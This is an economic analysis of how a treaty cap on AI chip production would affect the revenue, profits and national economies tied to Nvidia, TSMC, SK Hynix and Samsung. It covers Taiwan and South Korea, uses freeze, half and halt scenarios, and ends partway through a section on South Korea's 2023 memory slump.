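Nvidia has already lost sales to one sudden export restriction. It designed the H20 chip for China, with performance low enough to comply with US export rules. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the chip, which stopped sales almost at once.

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and for parts it had agreed to buy, according to Game Industry Library. Without the charge, its gross margin for the quarter would have been 71.3% instead of 61.0%. Nvidia recovered only $180 million of the charge in the following quarter.

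The August 2026 filing gives a rough idea of the lost sales. Revenue from customers with headquarters in China fell from $9.7 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $4.0 billion in the next quarter. These figures include gaming chips and products for use outside China, so they don't measure H20 sales exactly.

Nvidia as a whole recovered quickly. Its revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was $57.0 billion, 62% more than a year before, and Nvidia (2025) said that cloud companies had bought all its available chips. Nvidia reported that revenue for the full fiscal year rose by 65% to $215.9 billion.

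H20 sales did not recover, reaching only about $50 million in the October 2025 quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings calls. Nvidia later received American licences to sell small numbers of the more powerful H200 in China, but the Chinese government restricted the purchases. Nvidia took another charge of $0.4 billion, and the H200s it shipped there made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

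The recovery in Nvidia's total sales is little help in predicting the effects of a worldwide cap. After the H20 restriction, Nvidia could sell newer chips to American customers who wanted more than it could make. A worldwide halt would close every market at once, and Nvidia's supply commitments are now many times larger than they were then. The inventory charge is probably a better guide, since it shows that Nvidia can lose billions on parts within weeks of a ban even while the rest of its business is booming.

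### Losing customers to producers outside the cap

If a country such as China stayed out of the agreement, its chipmakers could sell to customers who could not get enough Nvidia chips. During a freeze, this would lower the price Nvidia could charge but not the number of chips it sold, because it would still have more buyers than chips.

If outside producers supplied a tenth of the chips that a freeze removed in fiscal 2028, Nvidia's revenue in the example above would fall from $545 billion to about $529 billion. If they supplied half, its revenue would fall to about $477 billion, still more than the $430 billion it would receive with no price rise.

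A halt would be much worse for Nvidia, since outside producers would be the only source of new chips. They could charge very high prices and use the profits to expand. But Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's EUV machines, so they would struggle to replace Nvidia's output within three years.

The damage to Nvidia would outlast the cap. Customers who had rewritten their software for another company's chips would have less reason to return, and that company would have gained experience and scale. Samsung gained in a similar way from the limits on Japanese memory chips in the 1980s.

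China offers some evidence that customers may not return once a chip designer loses them. Huang estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, and VectorShift attributes the missing H20 orders partly to growing competition there and partly to geopolitics. But Beijing also restricted the H200, which kept out Nvidia chips that some customers may have wanted. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a government can use a gap in supply to favour its own chipmakers than that customers would choose to stay with those chipmakers.

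### Would lower sales mean less research?

Opponents of export controls often argue that chip designers fund research from their sales, so lost sales lead to worse chips later. The same argument could apply to a production cap. It is plausible if production is halted, but Nvidia's accounts give little support for it if production is frozen or halved.

Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the quarter to July 2026, 64% more than a year earlier, even though it sold almost no data-centre chips in China. This is only weak evidence that losing sales need not reduce research, because Nvidia's total sales more than doubled. The stronger evidence is that its research budget is about $28 billion a year, while it would earn $161 billion of gross profit under a cap that halved production, even with no price rise. It also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and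 share repurchases in the October quarter alone, so it could reduce those payments substantially before it had to cut research.

During a halt, Nvidia would have to pay for research mainly from savings or borrowing. Its cash and debt securities at the end of July would cover about two years of research at the current rate of spending, if it had no other expenses. Managers would probably cut research well before the money ran out, unless they were confident that sales would resume.

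Nvidia's incentive to do research may matter more than its ability to pay for it. A cap on the number of chips would give Nvidia a reason to make each one better, so it might even spend more on research. Under a cap on computing power, faster chips would be less valuable, though Nvidia could still gain from making chips cheaper or more energy-efficient. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict much of this research anyway.

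A cap could also make research more expensive, because each scarce chip that Nvidia's engineers used would be one the company could have sold at a high price. Nvidia's spending on computing for research rose by 127% in the year to July 2026, while its spending on pay and benefits rose by 30%.

### AMD, Broadcom and smaller designers

AMD and Broadcom depend less on AI chips than Nvidia does. AMD also makes processors for PCs, ordinary servers and game consoles, and Broadcom also sells business software and chips for networks and phones. A halt could eliminate up to 93% of Nvidia's revenue. A company that earned half of its revenue from AI chips would lose that half, but its other products would still help pay for its engineers and offices.

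Sales of some of these other products would fall too. Broadcom's network chips connect AI chips in data centres, and AMD's server processors work alongside them, so customers who received fewer AI chips would need fewer of both. However, AMD and Nvidia might sell more PC chips if a cap left more factory capacity for ordinary memory, which could make PCs cheaper. Nvidia reported that high memory prices were holding back consumer PC sales in the quarter to July 2026.

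AMD would have more to lose from a freeze than its present sales suggest. If governments based permits on past output, AMD could not gain market share with a better chip unless it bought permits from its rivals. Nvidia would keep its lead without having to defend it. AMD would still benefit from higher prices or from selling its permits.

Broadcom's losses would depend on who received the permits for the chips it helps Google design. If Google received them, Broadcom would have little power to raise its prices, because Google could keep the scarcity rent by using the chips in its own data centres. Broadcom would then lose sales without earning a higher margin on the rest. If Broadcom received the permits, it could demand a share of the rent.

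New designers would probably lose the most relative to their size. If permits were based on past output, a start-up that had not yet sold any chips would receive none, and it would have no other products to keep it in business. Governments could reserve some permits for newcomers, but under a fixed cap every chip allotted to a start-up would be one fewer for Nvidia, AMD or Google.

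## What would TSMC and Taiwan lose?

TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google, so the total number of wafers they order matters more to TSMC than which of them can sell chips. In the quarter ending September 2026, its revenue rose 41% in dollars to $46.7 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Its net income was NT$763 billion, or about $24 billion.

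TSMC spent $13.8 billion on plant and equipment in the quarter and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion over the year, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of its October earnings call. The company expects its 2026 revenue to be 44% higher than in 2025, according to *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). That would be about $176 billion.

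### How much of TSMC's revenue comes from AI chips?

TSMC doesn't report AI chip revenue separately in its quarterly breakdown. It counts AI chips under high-performance computing, which brought in 68% of revenue in the September quarter but also includes processors for laptops, desktops and game consoles (TweakTown, *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history*). The category made up 57% of a smaller total a year earlier, so its revenue rose by about $12.9 billion, which was 95% of TSMC's growth.

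TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that AI accelerators made up a "high-teens percent" of the company's 2025 revenue, or about $22 billion. He expected revenue from them to grow by an average of 55% to 60% a year between 2024 and 2029. At that rate, they would make up about 20% of TSMC's revenue in 2026. If they instead account for all the growth in high-performance computing revenue since 2025, their share is now about 42%.

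The lower figure is probably too low. Nvidia's production costs for data-centre products are about $108 billion a year. If TSMC receives a third of that, as it does for the B200, Nvidia alone provides 19% of TSMC's revenue, and Google, AMD and Amazon buy AI chips too. The examples below assume that AI chips provide 30% of TSMC's revenue, or $56 billion a year at the September quarter's rate.

The table shows how much AI chip revenue TSMC would lose over three years if its prices did not change and it found no other work for its factories. The 50% growth rate is the same arbitrary one as before, slightly below Wei's forecast.

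| Example cap | Revenue lost if no growth | Revenue lost if 50% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | $0 | $231 billion |
| Half | $84 billion | $315 billion |
| Halt | $168 billion | $399 billion |

If governments gave the permits to TSMC, it could raise its prices to recover much of its loss from a cap that froze or halved output. If output were halved, TSMC could keep its AI revenue at $56 billion by doubling what it charges for wafers and packaging, which would add only about 6% to the price of a B200. TSMC describes its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic", so it might not raise prices that much. If Nvidia held the permits, TSMC would have spare capacity and little power to raise prices.

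### Why profit would fall faster than revenue

A chip factory costs billions of dollars to build and equip. TSMC spreads this cost over the life of the equipment as depreciation, which continues even when the machines are idle. Depreciation and amortisation came to NT$199 billion in the June quarter, or 39% of operating costs, according to TSMC's *Consolidated Condensed Balance Sheet* (2026).

Suppose a halt had removed 30% of that quarter's revenue. Among the other costs, TSMC would have stopped buying materials and electricity for the idle lines, but it would probably have kept its engineers and research for a while. The table shows one case in which the other costs fall by 30%, in line with revenue, and one in which they fall by only 15%.

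| NT$ billion, June quarter | Actual | Halt, other costs down 30% | Halt, other costs down 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,270 | 889 | 889 |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 199 | 199 | 199 |
| Other operating costs | 311 | 217 | 264 |
| Operating profit (rounded) | 761 | 473 | 427 |
| Change in profit | | −38% | −44% |

A cap that halved AI chip output would have about half this effect, reducing operating profit by 19% to 22%.

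TSMC's recent growth suggests the higher estimates are more accurate. Between the June quarters of 2025 and 2026, its revenue rose by 36% but its cost of revenue rose by only 6%. Higher prices and a weaker Taiwan dollar explain part of the difference, but making more chips evidently added little to costs, so TSMC would save little by making fewer.

When electronics sales were weak in 2023, TSMC's profit fell faster than its revenue. TSMC (2023) reported that third-quarter revenue was 10.8% lower than a year earlier and net income was 24.9% lower. Margins were lower, and fixed costs took up a larger share of revenue.

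A halt would still probably not bankrupt TSMC. Even if none of its costs fell, it would have to lose 60% of its revenue before it made an operating loss. It also held $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. Depreciation lowers reported profit but uses no cash, because TSMC has already paid for the machines.

TSMC could also cancel its expansion if AI chip production were halted. Its capital spending in the September quarter was NT$443 billion, almost exactly the revenue it would lose if AI chips made up 30% of its sales. Cutting that spending could therefore keep its cash flow roughly level for a time, while passing much of the immediate loss to builders and equipment makers such as ASML.

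### Could phone and computer chips fill the idle lines?

AI chips share most of their manufacturing steps with the processors in phones and laptops. TSMC already moves work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines and is converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Other customers would want some of the capacity freed by a cap, since TSMC's most advanced lines have been full.

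But TSMC's other customers would have to order much more. Phone chips bring in about $39 billion a year, so phone chip sales alone would have to more than double to replace $56 billion of AI chips. If all of TSMC's other customers bought 10% more, that would add $13 billion, which is less than a quarter of the revenue lost if AI chip production stopped and almost half of the revenue lost if it were halved.

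Even 10% may be optimistic. A cap might help phone and PC sales by making memory cheaper, but TSMC would also lose orders for the ordinary processors and network chips that go into AI data centres.

The extra chips could be profitable. TSMC expected the gross margin on its 3-nanometre process to reach the company average during 2026. If it had to offer a 30% discount to attract new orders, and costs per wafer stayed the same, its operating margin on those orders would be about 43% instead of 60%.

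But existing customers would ask for the discount too. A 30% price cut on current phone chips would cost TSMC about $12 billion a year, nearly as much as the $13 billion that new orders would bring in, so TSMC might do better to leave some lines idle.

Packaging lines would be harder to fill, because phones and ordinary PCs don't use high-bandwidth memory and so have little need for CoWoS. Advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and TSMC expected a share in the low teens for 2026.

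### Does TSMC's caution protect it?

TSMC has a reputation for expanding carefully. When an analyst asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei said he was "very nervous" about it and that careless investment would be a "big disaster". He had spent months asking cloud companies about their finances and how they use AI. TSMC has since sent teams to check on data-centre construction and power supplies in the United States. Its capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean report on the October call.

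This caution reduces the damage a cap could do, because a company that had built enough factories to meet every order would be left with more idle ones. TSMC also has customers waiting, and much of its equipment can make other chips.

However, TSMC's checks are designed to detect weak demand, and a cap could arrive while demand was still strong. TSMC cannot judge the chances of an international treaty from a cloud company's bank balance.

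TSMC has also become less cautious about expanding. In January it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, and in July it raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion. Analysts on average expect it to spend $75 billion in 2027, and UBS expects $90 billion, according to 张. TSMC is building nearly 20 plants. It is also adding another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, although it does not normally expand a process that has reached its planned capacity.

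TSMC's spending on new equipment would make a freeze more costly. If it depreciated $62 billion of new equipment evenly over five years, it would add about $12 billion a year to its depreciation, now about $25 billion. Under a freeze, new AI lines would add to this expense without giving TSMC any more AI chips to sell. With enough warning, TSMC could avoid some of the expense, but it says that developing a new process and building the capacity for it takes five to seven years. By the time a cap took effect, TSMC would already have paid for many factories intended for the end of the decade.

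### Exports and value added

Taiwan exports AI chips and the servers that contain them. Firms such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble the servers, and much of the money from server exports goes to foreign companies.

A rack of 72 Rubin chips is an extreme example. If Quanta ships one from Taiwan for $7.8 million, Taiwan's exports rise by about that much. Almost $4 million of this pays for the Rubin chips, and most of that is Nvidia's margin. Much of the memory comes from South Korea. At a 10% margin, Quanta keeps $780,000. If TSMC receives about 6% of the price of the chips, as with the B200, it gets $240,000. Taiwan's share is then about $1 million, or 13% of the export value. Taiwanese cooling systems, circuit boards and power supplies would raise the figure somewhat.

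Taiwan adds a much larger share of the value in TSMC's sales than in server exports. TSMC's operating profit and depreciation made up 76% of its revenue in the June quarter, and counting wages would raise its value added further. Each dollar of lost TSMC sales would therefore reduce Taiwan's GDP by nearly six times as much as a dollar of lost server exports.

This rough estimate of the total assumes, for illustration, that Taiwan's GDP is a round NT$30 trillion a year (about $940 billion). The TSMC row uses the same two cases as the profit calculation. The server row assumes that server makers earn 10% on all of Nvidia's data-centre products and that half of this work is done in Taiwan. Both assumptions are generous, so the row shows an upper limit.

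| Yearly loss compared with today, share of GDP | Freeze | Half | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 0% | 1.9% to 2.2% | 3.8% to 4.5% |
| Server assembly | 0% | up to 1.3% | up to 2.5% |
| Total | 0% | about 2% to 3.5% | about 4% to 7% |

The estimate leaves out price rises, new orders for other chips and the effects on the rest of the economy. It also treats all of TSMC's production as Taiwanese, although the company makes some of its chips in Arizona and Japan.

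A freeze would stop Taiwan's AI industry from growing, which would be a considerable loss in itself. TSMC's operating profit and depreciation together rose by NT$309 billion between the June quarters of 2025 and 2026, or about 4% of a quarter's GDP in the example. Most of this increase probably came from AI, including the ordinary processors in AI data centres, because high-performance computing provides nearly all of TSMC's growth. The 4% is not directly comparable with Taiwan's official growth rate, because it includes changes in prices and the exchange rate.

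Taiwanese residents would lose less income than Taiwan would lose in GDP, because GDP includes the profits that belong to foreign investors, who own most of TSMC's shares.

### How the loss would spread

Investment would probably fall first, perhaps before the cap took effect. TSMC plans to build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years. Its yearly capital budget equals about 6.6% of Taiwan's GDP in the example, but much of that money goes to foreign machine makers or plants abroad. If a quarter of the budget pays for Taiwanese construction and services, cancelling the whole budget would reduce GDP by about 1.7%. A freeze would cause some of this loss even though chip production stayed level.

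The server assemblers would have much less idle equipment to pay for than TSMC, because most of their costs are parts, which they would stop buying when orders stopped. But their margins are thin, so a firm that had already bought chips and memory for cancelled orders could lose more on that stock than it normally earns in a year. They also employ many people for each dollar of value added.

TSMC employs less than 1% of Taiwanese workers. A halt would therefore reduce GDP and tax revenue by a larger percentage than employment, at least at first. Job losses would be more likely on building sites, at server factories and among small suppliers.

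Taiwan's tax revenue would fall with TSMC's profits. The company's income tax expense was NT$271 billion in the first half of 2026. It expects a tax rate of 17% to 18% for the year, so the fall in operating profit under a halt would reduce its tax by roughly NT$200 billion to NT$235 billion ($6 billion to $7 billion) a year. Taiwan's government would lose most of that.

Households would feel the loss through their savings. TSMC is by far the largest company on Taiwan's stock market, so even people who own only a local index fund depend on it. Its 2026 dividends are NT$24 a share, about NT$620 billion in total, and it could reduce them if a cap lasted. Families who felt poorer would spend less in shops and restaurants.

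Fewer chip exports would bring fewer US dollars into Taiwan, so the Taiwan dollar would tend to fall. That would offset some of TSMC's losses and help other exporters, such as makers of machinery and bicycles. TSMC's September-quarter revenue grew by 50.9% in Taiwan dollars but only 41.2% in US dollars, because the Taiwan dollar was weaker than a year before. But households would pay more for imports, including fuel, nearly all of which Taiwan buys abroad.

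### The slumps of 2001 and 2009

Taiwan has been through two severe falls in electronics demand. In 2001, after the dot-com boom, companies cut back on computers and telecoms equipment. In 2009, the financial crisis reduced orders for almost everything. Taiwan's GDP shrank by roughly 1% to 2% in each of those years.

A halt could be worse, since the direct loss alone would be about 4% to 7% of GDP in the example above. The comparison is imperfect because GDP in 2001 and 2009 also reflected other changes in the economy, such as growth in some industries and government attempts to limit the damage. But it suggests that a halt would cause a very serious recession in Taiwan, while halving production might cause a downturn like those in 2001 and 2009.

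TSMC recovered quickly from the 2009 slump, as customers had run down their stocks and needed chips again. TSMC (2009) reported that its third-quarter revenue was 21.2% higher than in the second quarter and only 3.3% lower than a year before. Net income was almost unchanged from the previous year.

Under a three-year cap, TSMC could not recover in this way, however much customers wanted its chips. Lower interest rates or public spending could support Taiwanese shops and builders, but they could not bring back AI chip orders that the law forbade. A cap would be milder than the 2009 crisis in one respect, because foreign demand for Taiwan's other exports would not necessarily fall too.

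### Would a cap make Taiwan less safe?

Many Taiwanese regard the chip industry as a "silicon shield" against an attack by China, which claims the island as its territory. They argue that a war would damage China's economy because its factories need Taiwanese chips, and that the United States and its allies have a reason to defend Taiwan because they need the chips even more. If a cap made the world less dependent on Taiwan, it might weaken both deterrents, and GDP would not measure the added danger.

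The first part has little to do with AI chips. American export controls already stop China from buying the best ones, so it has less to lose if their production ends. China depends more on Taiwan for the chips in phones, cars and industrial machines, which a cap would not restrict. On the assumption used here, TSMC would keep about 70% of its revenue even under a halt.

The second part is more relevant, because American companies buy most of TSMC's AI chips. A freeze would leave them as dependent on Taiwan as they are now, and scarcity might make each chip more valuable to them. A halt would remove one important American interest in Taiwan, although Apple and other companies would still need TSMC's processors.

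Some doubt that the shield works at all. China's leaders see Taiwan mainly as a question of sovereignty and might accept enormous economic losses to gain control of it. American support began long before TSMC existed and also has other motives, such as Taiwan's position in the western Pacific.

Taiwan's "silicon shield" may be weakening even without a cap. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion and has said that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will eventually be there. A cap could slow this move by making new American factories unnecessary. But the United States might insist that plants on its soil receive a large share of the quota, which would weaken the shield faster.

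AI chips could also make an attack on Taiwan more likely. If China's leaders believed that advanced AI would give the United States a decisive military advantage, they would have a reason to destroy or blockade the factories that make the chips. A cap that both countries trusted would weaken that motive.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, Beijing would have a formal say over Taiwan's most important industry through the executive council, where Taiwan might have no vote. Many Taiwanese would probably object even if the cap were generous.

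Nobody can reliably measure how much a cap would change the chance of war, but a simple calculation gives the increase at which the lost deterrence would cost Taiwan as much as the lost production. If a war would cost one year's GDP, leaving aside the deaths, a halt would have to raise the yearly risk of war by 4 to 7 percentage points. If a war would cost five years' GDP, an increase of about 1 percentage point would be enough.

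## What would SK Hynix, Samsung and South Korea lose?

Under a cap, SK Hynix and Samsung could keep their memory factories busy by making ordinary memory instead of memory for AI chips, but the price of ordinary memory would fall. They might therefore lose more than TSMC, which would lose its earnings from the chips it no longer made.

### HBM's small share of record sales

In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion), or 80% of its revenue, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). Samsung's chip division made 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Memory accounted for 140.7 trillion won of that revenue, and the foundry and chip-design businesses for the rest.

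High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which a cap would restrict directly, makes up a small share of these sales. The broker Bernstein estimated HBM revenue from regional export statistics, as reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026).

| Quarter to September 2026 | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|
| Memory revenue, trillion won | 140.7 | 104.6 |
| Operating profit, trillion won | 106.5 (all chips) | 83.3 |
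| HBM revenue (Bernstein), trillion won | about 11.5 | about 10.1 |
| HBM share of memory revenue | 8% | 10% |

The figure for SK Hynix may be too low. Bernstein's growth rates imply that SK Hynix and Samsung sold almost equal amounts of HBM in the June quarter, but Counterpoint, a market research firm, estimated SK Hynix's share of the HBM market in that quarter at 50% and Samsung's at 33%. If Counterpoint's ratio and Bernstein's figure for Samsung's sales are both right, HBM provided about 14% of SK Hynix's revenue in the September quarter.

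HBM's share is small because ordinary memory has become expensive. Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 270% above its 2025 average, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026). Much of the demand comes from data centres, which also need standard DRAM modules for servers and solid-state drives for storage. SK Hynix shipped over 40% more of its latest server DRAM than in the previous quarter. It's hard to tell how much of this memory is used for AI, since the same modules and drives work in ordinary servers.

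### From HBM to ordinary memory

HBM and ordinary DRAM use the same wafer capacity. By the industry's rule of thumb, a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, because each layer needs room for vertical connections and one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. A cap on AI chips would therefore free enough capacity to make about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for every gigabyte of HBM that Nvidia no longer needed.

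At November's prices, memory makers would bring in more revenue by switching from HBM to ordinary DRAM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia pays about $2,900 for the 192 gigabytes of HBM in a B200. The same wafers could make 576 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, or 288 chips of two gigabytes each. Large customers paid $51 for such a chip in November, according to *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026), so the 288 chips would sell for about $14,700, five times as much as the HBM.

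The true gap is probably smaller, since the newer HBM4 sells for more and many customers buy ordinary DRAM under contracts with price ceilings. But SK Hynix's finance chief also implied that ordinary DRAM is now more profitable than HBM, saying that higher HBM4 prices would narrow the gap in 2027, according to *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (박, 2026).

The switch is also practical. When SK Hynix had trouble getting a customer to approve its HBM4 in 2026, it moved some of its HBM capacity to server and low-power DRAM, according to TrendForce. Under a cap, the machines that stack and connect HBM layers would be used much less, but the wafer lines, which cost far more, would keep running.

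A halt would lower the price of ordinary memory, because supply would rise just as AI data centres stopped ordering it for new servers. If prices held, SK Hynix could earn more under a halt than it does now.

### An example with current prices

Suppose HBM uses a fifth of all DRAM wafers, and servers with AI chips take a fifth of the ordinary DRAM. Halting AI chip output would then raise the supply of ordinary DRAM by 25% and reduce demand for it by 20% at any given price. Halving output would raise supply by 12.5% and reduce demand by 10%.

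The illustrative table shows how the price of the $51 chip would change and how much revenue SK Hynix and Samsung would lose together, assuming the price of HBM stays the same. At the September quarter's rate, the two companies sell $65 billion of HBM and about $447 billion of ordinary DRAM a year. These figures are calculated from Bernstein's estimates and TrendForce's DRAM figures in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026).

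| Elasticity of demand for ordinary DRAM | Chip price, half | Chip price, halt | Yearly loss, half | Yearly loss, halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $33 | $21 | $158 billion | $283 billion |
| 1 | $41 | $33 | $77 billion | $155 billion |
| 1.5 | $44 | $38 | $46 billion | $97 billion |

Lost HBM sales account for $33 billion of each loss if production were halved and $65 billion if it were halted. The rest comes from ordinary DRAM, which no law would restrict. At an elasticity of 1 or below, SK Hynix and Samsung would lose more on ordinary DRAM than on HBM.

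Nearly all the lost revenue would come out of profit, because the factories would process as many wafers as before. SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division currently earn operating profit at a rate of about $570 billion a year. In the example, halving AI chip output would reduce that profit by 8% to 28%, and halting output would reduce it by 17% to 50%.

The elasticity is probably low at first. A phone maker that has already designed next year's models won't double their memory just because memory has become cheaper. Over three years, designers would find uses for the extra memory. Flamm's figure of 1.5 for an early DRAM might then be a better guide, because it covers five years of sales. The loss would therefore be greatest soon after the cap began. Memory makers could also limit the fall by cutting output, as they did in 2023.

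A freeze would keep HBM sales at their present level, but it would still affect ordinary memory, because HBM would otherwise take a growing share of DRAM wafers. If AI chip output would otherwise have grown by 50% in a year and the total number of DRAM wafers stayed the same, a freeze would leave 14% more ordinary DRAM on the market than no cap would. By the end of that year, the price of ordinary DRAM would be below its no-cap level by about as much as in the table's "half" scenario.

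The losses would depend partly on the cap's design. HBM is so scarce that Nvidia has reportedly moved some products from 12 layers of memory to eight, and SK Hynix believes customers are doing this to build more chips from the same amount of memory. Under a cap on the number of chips, customers would instead put more memory on each chip, so HBM sales might fall by less than chip output.

New factories could make the glut worse. Samsung planned to invest 76.8 trillion won in its chip business in 2026, and it says a new factory takes more than three years to start production, according to an account of its July earnings call. Many of the plants that memory makers are building for the AI boom would therefore open during a three-year cap. SK Hynix has some room to slow down because it is building factory shells early but will install machines only as demand requires, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지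 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026).

The table leaves out flash memory, which is used in solid-state drives. A cap would also reduce orders for data-centre drives, and flash factories cannot easily switch to DRAM.

Memory prices could also fall much further than in the table if a cap persuaded cloud companies that the AI boom was over. If Samsung's average price returned to its 2025 level, it would be 73% below its average for the first nine months of 2026. Even then, the two companies might not make losses. In the September quarter of 2025, when the boom had hardly begun, Samsung made an operating profit of about 12 trillion won and SK Hynix about 11 trillion.

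Both firms could also survive a long slump. SK Hynix had 98.7 trillion won more cash than debt at the end of September, and Samsung had net cash of 167.6 trillion won at the end of June.

### Who would gain from cheaper memory?

A PC with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight of the $51 chips, or $408 worth. At an elasticity of 1, halving AI chip output would save the PC's maker about $82, and halting it would save about $147. Competition would lead PC makers to pass much of the savings on to buyers. SK Hynix expects expensive and scarce memory to reduce shipments of PCs and phones, so if memory were cheaper, some people who now put off buying a computer would buy one.

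Samsung sells memory but also uses it in its own products. Its phone, television and appliance business made an operating loss of 0.8 trillion won in the September quarter, according to *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (박, 2026), and cheaper memory would lower that business's costs. The savings would be small compared with what Samsung's chip division would lose, since the division earns more than 100 trillion won a quarter. SK Hynix makes no phones and would not have these savings.

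Other memory makers would also lose. Micron sells HBM, as the Korean firms do. Taiwan's Nanya has never made parts for AI chips, but it earns its money from older kinds of DRAM, which have become scarce because the three big producers moved to more advanced products. Its DRAM revenue rose by 60% in one quarter, to $4.2 billion. Nanya could lose much of that gain if the big producers moved wafers from HBM back to ordinary memory.

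Most of the fall in ordinary memory prices is a transfer from memory makers to their customers, so a global estimate should not count it all as a cost. For South Korea, lower prices would be mostly a cost, since the country exports most of its memory.

### What would long-term contracts protect?

Memory makers used to sell much of their output at prices that changed every few months, but during the shortage they have persuaded customers to sign multi-year contracts. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years, which cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices can move only within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of its October earnings call.

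Samsung's contracts also run for five years and can be extended. By July, Samsung had received about a quarter of the advance payments its customers had promised and had set minimum prices for ordinary memory, according to *삼성전자 "글로벌 5대 고객과 LTA…메모리 60~70% 장기계약"* (권, 2026). In October, it had contracts with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten more. It wants such contracts to cover 60% to 70% of its capacity in 2030, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026).

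The minimum prices could substantially reduce the firms' losses. Neither firm has published them, so this example assumes they are 20% below today's prices and apply to half of all sales. In the table's worst case, the market price falls by 59%, but the average price the firms received would fall by only about 40% if every customer honoured its contract.

Some customers would try to get out of their contracts, though. If a cloud company had promised to pay at least $10 billion for memory that now cost $6 billion on the open market, it could save $4 billion by breaking the contract. Losing a $1 billion deposit would not be enough to stop it. SK Hynix could sue for the rest, but it would hope to keep selling to that customer for decades, so it would probably accept a lower price in return for a longer contract.

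HBM contracts offer less protection under a halt. Both firms have settled their HBM prices and volumes for 2027, but a customer who could no longer legally make AI chips would have a stronger case for refusing delivery than one who just wanted a lower price.

Contracts also cover less than some of the firms' statements suggest. SK Hynix says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out until 2029, but that includes orders still under negotiation. It describes these orders as very likely to go ahead because they are based on customers' specific purchasing plans, which a cap would change.

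### South Korea's exports and income

South Korea exported $63 billion of chips in November 2026, 265% more than a year earlier. Its total exports doubled to $121.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Chips made up 51.8% of total exports, up from about 28% a year earlier, and accounted for three-quarters of the increase in total exports. Its $48.6 billion trade surplus was smaller than its chip exports.

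These figures include processors and other chips, but most of the growth came from higher memory prices. Exports of computers, a category that includes solid-state drives for data centres, rose fivefold to $7.1 billion.

Xinhua puts exports at about half of the South Korean economy, which fits a GDP of roughly 3,000 trillion won ($2.3 trillion) a year. Assuming GDP is that size, the losses in the table would be about 2% to 7% of GDP if AI chip output were halved and 4% to 13% if it stopped. The upper ends of these ranges are about twice those for Taiwan.

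Some of this money would have gone to people outside South Korea, because SK Hynix makes some of its DRAM in China and foreign investors own a large part of both companies. The firms' savings would cover much of the loss at first. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, mostly by buying back shares, and it could stop doing so without laying anyone off.

The official growth rate might understate the damage. Real GDP measures output at constant prices, so a DRAM chip counts the same whether it sells for $51 or $21. If Samsung's factories switched from HBM to ordinary memory and stayed busy, real GDP would fall much less than the country's income. South Koreans would produce almost as much but could buy fewer imports with it.

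Real GDP would fall later, as companies and households reduced their spending. In the example, Samsung's chip investment in 2026 equals about 2.6% of GDP. If Samsung halved that investment, and half of the cancelled spending would have gone to South Korean builders and suppliers, GDP would be about 0.6% lower.

The firms' losses would reduce the value of households' savings, as in Taiwan. On the day SK Hynix published its October results, its shares rose by almost 11% and South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, gained more than 6%. Other shares rose that day too, but SK Hynix and Samsung are large enough to move the whole index.

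The won, like the Taiwan dollar, would probably fall. That would reduce memory makers' losses, because they sell in dollars and pay many of their costs in won. SK Hynix lost 11.6 trillion won on currency movements in the September quarter, when the won rose.

### The slump of 2023

South Korea's last memory slump was mild by comparison. In 2023 its chip exports fell by almost a quarter, to just under $100 billion, or about 16% of all exports. Economic growth slowed to about 1.5%, from more than 2.5% the year before.

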